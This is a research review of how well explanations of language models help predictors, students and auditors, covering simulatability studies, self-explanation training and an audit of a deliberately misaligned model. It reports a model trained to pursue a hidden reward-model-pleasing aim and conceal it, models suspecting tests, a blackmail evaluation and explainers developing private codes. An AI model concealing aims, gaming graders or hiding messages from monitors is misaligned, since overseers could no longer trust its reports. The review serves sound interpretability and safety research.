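Testing GPT-4o-mini in 24,560 settings cost about $7. Each setting counted as a vote that ranked the explanation methods, because accuracies from different datasets or target models aren't comparable. A method's final rank depended on how many of the others it matched or beat in at least half of the settings.

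When GPT-4o-mini could see the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference. The researchers suspected that it was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts, so they also ran tests that replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" for "surgeon". In those tests, the explanations produced a clear gain.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) examined both results more closely. It used six datasets and four open predictors with at most 15 billion parameters, and added two kinds of explanation, word-importance scores and reasons written in ordinary sentences. The concept methods ranked in broadly the same order as in the original study.

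When the class names were visible, explanations produced only small gains for three of the predictors, and the pattern was reversed for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. Some predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only the task description and the class names, without examples or explanations.

This is surprisingly high because the target model had misclassified half of the test texts. A predictor that always gave the correct label would have scored 0.5. If *a* is the share of the target model's errors that the predictor reproduces, its score can be at most

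0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × *a*,

so a score of 0.7 requires *a* to be at least 0.4. Presumably, the predictor and the target model often misread the same ambiguous texts.

Several other results also suggest that the predictors relied mainly on their own knowledge:

- Most predictions stayed the same when the researchers added examples or explanations.
- On one set of film reviews, the predictions matched the correct labels almost 100% of the time, whatever the prompt contained.
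- For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another listed words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against it. Both methods had an average score of 0.712.
- Telling the predictor explicitly to imitate another classifier generally lowered its score.

The gains were clearest for emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the predictors had more to learn about the target model. Poché and colleagues caution that these results don't prove the predictors ignored the explanations.

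Hiding the class names created a different problem, because explanations could then help the predictor by revealing what the labels meant. One baseline used only the class names as concepts. For a biography assigned to "Class_0", it might give "surgeon" as the concept. This doesn't explain how the target model recognises surgeons, but the predictor can use it to work out what "Class_0" means and then classify the biographies itself. The baseline beat every real concept method when labels were hidden. Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because "D.D.S." and "teeth" identify dentists just as well. Some of the benefit of explanations in the original hidden-label tests may therefore have come from decoding the labels.

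Poché and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Include more of the target model's errors, which reveal behaviour specific to that model.
- Add a baseline that only leaks the labels, and check that real explanations beat it.
- Use several predictors, preferably capable ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test with enough random samples, and report effect sizes as well as statistical significance.
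- Choose new or difficult tasks that the predictor can't easily solve from what it already knows.

Their experiments used fairly small predictors without step-by-step reasoning, and tasks that these models had probably encountered in training. A stronger predictor might make better use of explanations, but it might also solve more of the tasks without them. An engineer can measure the room for improvement by running the baseline before she collects explanations. If the baseline accuracy is too high, she should choose a harder task. She shouldn't keep only the cases the predictor got wrong, because its accuracy on those cases can only stay the same or rise, even if the explanations are useless.

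## What predictors, students and investigators gain from explanations

Recent measurements of usefulness mostly concern self-explanations, which a language model writes about its own answers when asked. They don't require a separate explainer, so they are a natural baseline for trained explainers. Researchers have usually tested whether self-explanations help predict a model's answers. Other work tests whether explanations help a student model imitate another model or help an investigator find out why a model misbehaves.

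### Predicting the answers of current models

In February 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 1,000 pairs of similar questions from each of seven datasets, and every question had two possible answers. Six datasets contained records about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, and responses to a bank's marketing. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes had failed.

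Each model answered the original question and wrote an explanation that discussed the evidence and listed the most important factors. Five predictor models then forecast its answer to the other question in the pair, once without the explanation and once with it. The last column below shows the normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
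|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% |

Explanations from each of the 18 models helped on average, with normalised gains between 11% and 37%. Larger models didn't reliably produce larger gains. The gain rose steadily with size in the Qwen family, but a Gemma model with only 4 billion parameters had the highest gain of all, and the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

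The gains behind these averages varied widely between tasks. The gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas, where explanations from several models made predictions worse (a gain of −30% for Gemma 3 12B). An engineer who plans to use explanations for one kind of decision should therefore test them on that kind.

The gain also depended on the predictors' tendency, without explanations, to expect the model to change its answer too often. When a model had kept its original answer, the Qwen predictor wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell from 17% to 12%. Predictions improved, but an explanation that strongly supported the original answer might have a similar effect even if its reasons were wrong.

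### Whether models explain themselves better than outsiders do

To find out how much of the gain was specific to the model, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. They used the top three models from each family and excluded predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation.

| Family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, outside explanation | Difference in points |
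|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, self-explanations improved predictions more than explanations from other models did, even when those models were stronger. The differences were statistically significant but small. Explanations from other models provided 88% to 95% of the gain that self-explanations did. With a baseline accuracy of about 72%, self-explanations led to roughly 5 to 12 more correct predictions per 1,000 than the other models' explanations did.

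An explanation from a different model can mislead someone trying to predict a model's answers. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that she had been there for less than two years, while Sonnet's stressed that her salary and position were low for someone of her age with a degree. For a similar employee with more education who had been there for three to five years, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly anticipated both models' answers about the second employee when they read each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when they read the other model's.

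Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They point out that the Gemma models did no separate reasoning before answering, so the models' advantage can't come from access to a hidden reasoning text. However, a model could get this result without observing its own computation. If it has learned that short tenure makes people leave, this belief can shape both its answers and its explanations of them. The researchers also randomized whether the explanation came before or after the answer, and when it came first, it could have influenced the answer. The result is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information specific to the model, but it doesn't show how that information gets there.

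### Explanations that mislead every predictor

For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and 12.9% for the smallest Gemma, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

These figures probably overstate how often the explanation caused the error. They include every case in which all five predictors were wrong with the explanation, even cases where they would also have been wrong without it and cases where the target model's answer varied at random.

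One of the moral dilemmas shows how a convincing explanation can fail to predict a model's behaviour. A car can either continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red light. The two groups have the same professions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. GPT-5.2 explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into a crossing, and Opus cited a principle against taking active measures that harm others. When the men and women swapped places, both models chose to swerve, even though their stated principles still favoured continuing.

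Both models therefore chose the men's deaths in both versions, which suggests that gender influenced them, although neither explanation gave it as a reason. But each model answered each version only once, so an engineer would have to repeat the questions to find out whether the switch was consistent or partly random. Repetition matters particularly for dilemmas, because in another case GPT-5.2 explained that the two outcomes were equivalent and that it was choosing arbitrarily, and a single answer to a changed question can't show whether that is true.

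The researchers also looked for changes that made misleading explanations more common. In the breast cancer records, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the question was changed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. In the income records, changing race, sex or age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used complicated evidence, and that the results don't suggest a general attempt to hide social bias.

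An average can still hide individual failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, mainly because she was an executive. For a Black, divorced woman with the same job and education, it predicted the opposite. Its explanation of the first answer discussed the pay gap between men and women but didn't mention race or marital status. Because both differed between the two women, the case doesn't show which one mattered.

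### People gained confidence but little accuracy

All the predictors in that study were language models. In January 2026, Hong and Roth also tested people, using yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. They asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, first from its answer to the original question and then from both that answer and its explanation. They produced the follow-up questions in seven ways, with 100 questions for each.

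| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces the key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
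| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall improvement is only 14 correct answers out of 700. If the explanations changed more than about 50 predictions, some for the better and some for the worse, an improvement of this size wouldn't be statistically significant. But the volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model. These results suggest that confidence can grow much faster than understanding, even when nobody has trained the explanations to persuade.

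The volunteers' comments show that explanations tended to help when they stated a rule that the volunteers could apply directly to the follow-up. When the follow-up reversed a condition that the explanation hadn't discussed, the volunteers often remained unsure. In other cases, a persuasive detail led them away from a correct first guess. For example, one volunteer predicted that the model would judge police work dangerous because the explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

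The machine judges in the same study gained far more, about 30 percentage points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger. One likely reason is that the machine judges could decline to predict if they had no basis for a prediction, while people always had to guess. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on questions with added facts, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so declined predictions probably counted as failures.

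Explanations could raise a judge's score substantially just by leading it to make more predictions, even if those predictions are no more reliable. Suppose a judge predicts 50 out of 100 answers and gets 40 right, for a score of 40%. With explanations, it predicts 90 and gets 72 right. Its score rises by 32 points, although 80% of its predictions were correct both times.

The machine judge also agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. For yes-or-no answers, that is too low for the judge to replace people. An engineer who wants explanations to help people should therefore treat large machine gains as a reason to test the explanations on people, and should record how often each predictor declines to answer.

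### Which kind of explanation helps most

A self-explanation depends on what the model writes. An engineer can instead use feature attribution, in which a program changes parts of the input and measures which changes affect the answer most. In June 2026, Hong and Roth compared the two approaches on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered questions about encyclopedia passages. For 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, GPT-5 mini predicted a model's answer to one question after reading an explanation of its answer to the other.

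They turned the attributions into text with fixed templates. The sentence template, for instance, quoted one sentence as the one the model mainly relied on. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
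| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Short justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent text | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A plain template that quoted the most influential sentence was more useful than the models' own justifications. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the attributed evidence as a fluent sentence, most of the benefit disappeared. Hong and Roth conclude that the information in an explanation matters more than its fluency. The rewriting may have removed exact wording that the predictor needed, though they didn't isolate this cause.

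It is less clear what the predictor, GPT-5 mini, learned from the quoted sentence, since it already had the whole passage and the sentence had influenced the answer to a different question. The explanations may have shown how strictly a model kept to the passage, which would help predict when it would reply that the passage contained no answer. In both cases that the researchers describe in detail, the predictor had to judge whether the model would give that reply. In one, the target model's reasoning mentioned that a man called El Temür had supposedly poisoned a rival of Tugh Temür. The follow-up question asked who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür. After reading the reasoning, GPT-5 mini changed its prediction from "El Temür" to "no answer". This was a sensible inference from the passage, but the target model answered "El Temür".

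The three studies differ on whether step-by-step reasoning is more useful than an explanation written for a reader. In the June study, the reasoning was much more useful. In the January study, there was almost no difference, with average gains of 30.2 and 31.5 points for the weaker judge and 14.9 and 15.6 for the stronger one. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations written for readers consistently helped more than the reasoning in the Qwen 3 family.

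A likely explanation is that these labels cover very different texts. The June justifications were short and supported a single answer, while the follow-up could be about any other fact in the passage, so reasoning that covered more of the passage was more likely to be relevant. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the explanations discussed all the important factors in about 135 words, and the changed question differed in one or two of those factors. The reasoning was more than five times as long, so the relevant parts may have been harder to find. An engineer should therefore decide what readers will have to predict, then check whether the explanations cover it.

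Even a large gain in prediction accuracy doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, because a false rule can predict well. Suppose a model decides on loans by postcode, but its explanation cites income. If people in some postcodes usually earn more, the explanation will improve predictions for most real applicants but fail for a well-paid applicant from a poor area. Testing on real records avoids impossible cases but keeps many of the correlations that let a false rule predict well. If the explanation is important, it makes sense to add a few realistic cases that break those correlations.

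### Teaching a student to imitate the model

A predictor reads an explanation while making its forecast, which allows the explanation to give away the answer. Pruthi and colleagues avoided this in *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) by making explanations available only during training. The test works as follows:

1. A teacher model labels a set of inputs, and a method produces an explanation for each label.
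2. One student model learns to reproduce the labels with the help of the explanations. Another learns from the labels alone.
3. Both students predict the teacher's labels for new inputs, without explanations.

The value of the explanations is the difference in how accurately two students imitate the teacher, one trained with the explanations and one without. As in Hase and Bansal's test with people, the student has to learn something general that it can apply later. An explanation that only repeats the label adds nothing, because both students already have the labels.

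Pruthi and colleagues tested methods that highlight important words in text classification and question answering. Some methods helped students more than others, and the differences were moderately to highly consistent across types of student and ways of learning from the highlights. This consistency made the test a promising way to compare methods automatically. But the results concern highlighted words and older models, so they give little indication of how much written explanations would help.

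The test also measures the value of explanations in additional labels. Suppose a student trained on 200 film reviews agrees with the teacher 78% of the time, and explanations raise this to 84%. If a student without explanations needs 400 reviews to reach 84%, the explanations helped as much as 200 additional labels.

However, a student may improve because the explanations teach it the task. If they highlight words such as "dull" and "moving", the student could become better at judging reviews in general and so agree more often with any accurate teacher, including one that relies on different words. To help detect this, the engineer could measure agreement separately on inputs that the teacher gets wrong, where general skill helps less. She could also train another student on the same labels with explanations from a different model. Only the additional benefit from the teacher's own explanations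 would be evidence that they describe that teacher.

A student can also learn a private code from examples, so its success doesn't show that people can read the explanations. Training a student is a good way to check whether explanations reveal general patterns in a model's behavior, but the explanations also need a test on readers who take the words in their ordinary sense.

### Finding a hidden aim

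An investigator usually starts with a model that behaves oddly, several tools, and time to follow up on what she finds, but no specific answer to predict. A false claim in an explanation may therefore do her less harm than it would do a predictor, as long as she checks it, and a single correct hint can be enough to make the explanation useful.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its hidden aim was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. Reward models are systems that grade a language model's answers during training, and they sometimes reward the wrong things. The misaligned model had acquired this aim in two stages:

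1. It read synthetic documents about an invented study, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate, and another was an aversion to advising people to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the original experiment. It could talk to the model and, depending on the test, search its training data, read explanations from a natural language autoencoder, or inspect features from a sparse autoencoder. It had to submit a report on the root cause of the misalignment and the behaviours that followed from it. To succeed, the report had to establish that the model knew of its biases as documented errors of reward models, so finding a few odd behaviours wasn't enough.

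Both autoencoders had trained on general data that didn't include the documents about the invented study. The results depended on what training data the agent could search:

| Data the agent could search | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agent could find the root cause, which earlier tools hadn't reliably allowed | No reliable benefit |
| Initial training documents only | No benefit, because search alone worked well | No reliable benefit |
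| All training data | Agent succeeded more often | No reliable benefit |

In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read explanations of the model's activations throughout the reply. Some explanations described the behaviour as an example of known reward model biases, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

The sparse autoencoder found features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward model bias. In earlier research on the same model, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the documents about the invented study, and failed with one trained without them. Sparse autoencoders learn a fixed set of features from their training data, so they can easily miss an idea that rarely occurs in it.

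The comparison is better evidence of which tool is more useful than of whether its explanations are faithful. The explainer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. It may have decoded the connection to reward models from the activation, or it may have detected only the chocolate there and supplied the rest from its weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that training the autoencoder drew out the model's latent knowledge, which is compatible with either explanation.

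One way to distinguish them would be to give the same explainer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing a chocolate recipe. If the explanations still mentioned known biases, the explainer would be adding information that wasn't in the activations. An auditor might not mind, since she would have found a real secret of the misaligned model. But she couldn't conclude that it was thinking about reward models when it wrote the recipe.

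The choice of layer also made the task easier. The researchers trained both autoencoders just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward model bias. Explanations from a layer two thirds of the way through, a more common choice, mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know where to look could easily have chosen that layer and missed the root cause.

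The autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of biased behaviours that agents found. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already noticed with its cause. When the relevant documents were available, it was hard to do better than a simple search. Agents that could search only the initial training documents did better than agents that could search everything, because those with full access mostly looked at data from later training and missed the invented study. An investigator with access to the training data should probably search every stage of it before turning to an autoencoder.

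This evidence comes from one model with one planted aim, and another language model graded the reports. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until the grader agreed with their grades. They also added a rule that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the earlier instructions had undervalued. The rule seems reasonable, but the results depend on it because explanations of activations are this kind of evidence.

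### Screening for suspicions a model doesn't mention

Investigators can also use explanations to choose which conversations to examine closely. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test, they explained 50 random positions in each reply and flagged the conversation if any explanation indicated that the model recognised a test. This method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

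The method also missed cases. In an evaluation that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 wrote about its suspicion more often than the explanations revealed it. This is partly because 50 positions cover only a small fraction of a reply with thousands of tokens, but even explanations of positions right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. A flagged conversation is therefore a good place to start an investigation, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the model had no suspicion.

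## Training models to explain their own behaviour

The self-explanations discussed so far came from models not trained to explain themselves. Training a model to explain itself is easier in one respect than training an explainer of activations, because a developer can find the right answer by experiment. The developer changes an input, records whether the model's answer changes, and trains the model to predict such results. This is ordinary supervised training and needs no receiver.

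### From an experiment to a label

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran thousands of these experiments. One concerned a script containing a short function, randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number. Gemma-3-27B claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The researchers turned this mistake into a label as follows:

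1. They sampled 30 responses to the original prompt. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of them.
2. They renamed the parameters "a" and "b", left everything else the same, and sampled 30 more responses. Gemma made the mistake in one.
3. They wrote a claim that this edit would change how often the mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The rate had fallen by 83 points, so the label was "Yes".

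Gemma served only for evaluation, but the training examples for other models had the same form. The model receives its own earlier conversation, followed by the claim, and has to answer "Yes" or "No". The loss is

−log *p*(correct label | conversation, claim).

If the correct label is "Yes" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. If the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The words of the earlier conversation don't contribute to the loss.

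The researchers labelled a change of at least 50 percentage points "Yes" and a change of at most 15 "No", and discarded everything in between. For example, showing Gemma the function without the rest of the script raised the error rate only from about 87% to 93%, which would count as a "No". Some training labels are probably wrong, because the researchers sampled only 10 responses per prompt to determine them. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two samples of that size has a standard error of about 22 points.

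A model that answers in one word is unlikely to develop a private code, because the experiments determine what "Yes" and "No" mean. But the answer helps only someone who already suspects a particular cause, and anyone with access to the model could run the experiment instead. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat the task mainly as a way to measure how much a model can learn about its own behaviour.

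### Accuracy before and after training

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims, half of them true. The claims came mostly from real conversations in which Claude Opus 4.6 had noticed something unexpected and tested possible causes. These investigations cost about $26,000. To check that the improvement didn't depend on help from a stronger model, they also had Qwen3.5-397B investigate itself and trained it on 40,368 claims.

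They then tested both models on planted hints, which were absent from the training data. In one test, users gave their own opinion before asking whether a Reddit poster had behaved badly. In the other, a multiple-choice question came with a hint, such as a professor's supposed view. The models had to say whether their answer would change without the hint. It would change in half of the cases, and the accuracies below are averages of the reported success rates on the two halves.

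| Target model and hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 as outside predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple choice | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, the smaller model almost always answered "Yes" and the larger one almost always answered "No". The larger model still rarely answered "Yes" after training, so its accuracy understates how well it could tell true claims from false ones. An engineer could use the model's probability of "Yes" instead of its answer, and choose a cut-off using labelled cases.

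On claims from new investigations, the researchers scored each model by the probability that it rates a random true claim above a random false one. This score doesn't depend on a cut-off, and chance is 0.5. Both trained models improved substantially and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, even on simulated safety tests unlike the conversations they had trained on.

Opus had no training on either model's behaviour, so a fairer comparison is with an outside model trained on the same data. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical claims about Qwen, then did the same with claims about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The researchers found no evidence of privileged access, meaning information about its own internal state that a model can use and an outsider can't. They note that an earlier study of planted hints did find such an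 advantage with the same two models, so the question remains open. If there is no advantage, a developer who only needs predictions could train a separate model and leave the deployed one unchanged.

### Activation readers on the same task

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read activations help an outside predictor. Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 on claims about Gemma when it had only the conversation. It scored 0.808 with a natural language autoencoder added, 0.810 with a supervised activation reader and 0.812 with a sparse autoencoder. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural language autoencoder.

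The explanations usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the true claims. In one case, Gemma had to look up streaming goals and copied the channel "xqc" from an unrelated tool's default setting. The explanations described famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

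By contrast, the autoencoder helped in the search for a hidden aim. The researchers suggest that a planted secret stands out in an explanation because nothing in the prompt mentions it. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is often already in the prompt, and it is hard to tell which part matters.

### Labels that go stale

Training a model to explain itself also changes the model. Suppose a model answers A when the prompt contains "Hint: A" and B otherwise. For a prompt with the hint, the correct label is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the model stops following hints during training, it answers B with or without the hint, and the label is no longer correct.

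One remedy is to keep the behaviour fixed. In a variant of the Qwen3-8B training, Karvonen and colleagues added a KL penalty against the original model on 1% of the samples, which were ordinary conversations. On new conversations, the divergence was only 0.03, which they compare to the effect of storing a model's weights with 4 bits instead of 16. The variant also preserved the model's ability to reason before answering, which the normal training degraded.

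Unlike the KL penalty on an explainer's wording, this penalty applies to the model's ordinary replies and leaves its answers to questions about its behaviour free to change. It therefore keeps the labels valid but doesn't stop explanations from becoming unreadable or misleading.

The penalty didn't make the predictions more accurate. Karvonen and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since their models seemed to rely on what they had learned from the data about a model's habits rather than on access to their current state. The penalty is still useful because a developer could add explanation training after all other training without changing how the finished model behaves.

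### Explanations that followed a changing model

In June 2026, another study found that explanations can keep up with a model even when the labels don't. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B with the loss

average of [ −log *p*(*e* | *q*) ] + λ × average of KL(original model ‖ trained model).

Here *q* asks how the answer would change without a certain part of the prompt, and *e* is the correct reply for the original model. The KL term compares the two models' answers to the underlying questions. In the three tasks, the part of the prompt in question was a hint in a multiple-choice question, a system prompt about a Reddit story, or a description of the user that might affect whether the model refuses a request.

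The KL term reduced the changes in behaviour but didn't eliminate them, so the researchers repeated the experiments on the trained model and compared its explanations with both sets of results. In the task with hints, about 88% of explanations matched the model's current behaviour and 78.5% matched the original behaviour it had trained on. When the two behaviours differed and the explanation matched one of them, it matched the current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for Reddit stories and 63% for refusals. The researchers call this effect introspective coupling.

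To check whether the new behaviour was just easier to predict, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B to explain it. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, well below the model's accuracy when explaining its own behaviour.

In a further experiment, the model learned answers to nonsense questions about invented sciences alongside its usual training, but saw no explanations of those answers. It then correctly explained how a hint affected its answer for 90.5% of these questions and 79.8% of new ones. A model trained without the nonsense questions explained this behaviour no better than chance.

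### Why this might happen

Guo and colleagues propose that coupling emerges when the labels agree often enough with the model's current behaviour. Without the KL term, behaviour changed much more and the explanations matched the original model better than the current one. A KL weight of only 0.005 reversed this.

In a more direct test, they produced new labels at every training step and made a chosen share of them agree with the model's current behaviour. Coupling appeared when at least 70% agreed, while at 60% or less the explanations matched neither version of the model well. This threshold doesn't hold in general, because the test used a higher learning rate than the main experiments, and at the lower rate even many wrong labels did little damage.

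This may be why labels from another model also worked. Llama's labels agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, but a Qwen model trained entirely on Llama's labels still explained its own behaviour better than it explained Llama's. Using Llama's labels did lower the Qwen model's accuracy about its own behaviour from 88% to 69%.

The researchers also suggest that the model learns to explain an answer by reusing the computation that produces it. They copied activations from one prompt into another and measured how far this shifted the answer and the explanation. Across layers and positions, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 after training without the KL term and 0.20 before training. But the explanation also has to get the answer without the hint right, and for that answer the pattern was weaker and held in only one direction.

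Other results don't fit the account. At higher learning rates, the model moved further from its original behaviour, yet the advantage for current behaviour grew. The advantage also disappeared with small LoRA adapters, which reduce the compute needed by training only a limited number of added weights. It was absent at adapter ranks up to 80 and appeared at 96, where a higher rank means more capacity. Karvonen and colleagues used rank 64, which may be one reason they found no privileged access. Another could be that their questions were much more varied.

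Each of Guo and colleagues' models also learned about only one kind of change. It would be risky to assume that old labels are good enough for a new task. An engineer can easily check them by rerunning a few hundred experiments on the trained model and measuring how often its explanations match the new results.

### Using a predictor's success as the reward

An auditor who doesn't know which change to ask about needs a free-text explanation, but experiments alone don't provide a correct one for a model to imitate. Karvonen and colleagues tried training models on reports that the investigators had written about their experiments. Weak predictors did better with the resulting explanations than without them, but strong predictors did worse. The trained models learned to name specific causes confidently, and those causes were often wrong.

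Alternatively, developers can let the model write its own explanations and reward those that help a predictor forecast its answers. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applies this to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The model receives a question with a cue, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. A separate predictor reads the reasoning and the answer, then forecasts what the model would answer without the cue. If the forecast is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts. Training then makes the model more likely to produce reasoning that led to correct forecasts and less likely to produce the rest.

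For GPT-OSS-120B, this training raised the predictor's score by 35 points. The score combines how often the predictor recognised that a cue had changed the answer with how often it recognised that a cue hadn't. When the new question was a more general variation written by a language model, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The training also didn't generalise to cues that argued against an answer instead of for one. A likely reason is that the model can handle planted cues simply by mentioning whether the cue mattered, which is little help with other questions.

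The method also grades the chain of thought, which carries the risks for monitoring described earlier. The training pressure is less harmful here, though, because the model gets a higher reward for reporting an influence than for hiding it.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to state a general rule, two or three sentences long, for how it handles a category of requests, such as ones that could elicit hate speech. The reward came from a jury of language-model judges, which scored whether the model's response to a real request complied with the rule. In the final test, an outside predictor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicted whether the model would answer or refuse each of 400 requests. Gemini's normalised gain from reading the rules rose from −0.09 before training to 0.81 afterwards. When Gemini wrote requests that the model should refuse according to its rules,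 the model refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterwards.

The examples show how the rules improved. One category covered the model's identity, emotions and human control over AI. After training, the model's rule for this category was that it wouldn't explain how to hack credit card systems or describe methods of suicide. The rule has almost nothing to do with the category, but it is consistent with the model's behaviour because the model would answer nearly everything else. The model then wrote a company policy that gave an AI assistant final control over which projects to prioritise.

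Such a rule is useful because a reader can correctly infer from it that the model will probably comply. But much of the rise from 36% to 92% may have occurred because the new rules focus on extreme requests, which most chatbots refuse anyway. An auditor also can't learn from the rules what distinguishes the borderline cases within the category.

In early attempts, the rules often amounted to "be safe", which a judge can reconcile with almost any response. Pres and colleagues then required a fixed structure and chose judges with conflicting ethical views, who should disagree about vague rules. They also found that the training data must include both requests the model refuses and requests it answers, because otherwise a vague rule can score as well as a precise one.

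A model can also earn the same reward by changing its behaviour to fit the rule. When the researchers trained only the behaviour, the model's failure rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 15% to 0.5%, but the normalised gain was −0.29. A developer who wants to describe a model as it is should therefore train only the explanations and add a penalty for changes in behaviour, as the researchers did in the version that reached 0.81.

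A reward can also come from a model of human readers. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained five small networks on about 21,000 decisions to predict how people respond to a text and its explanation, then used those predictions as the reward. This is much cheaper than asking people during training, but like any trained judge model, the networks make errors that an explainer could exploit.

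### How the old problems could return

A predictor that trains together with the explainer acts as a receiver, so the two can develop a private code. For example, "I considered the evidence carefully" could come to mean that a hint changed the answer, and "I considered the evidence closely" that it didn't. Freezing the predictor prevents this but, as with any frozen reader, leaves fixed weaknesses that the explainer can learn to exploit.

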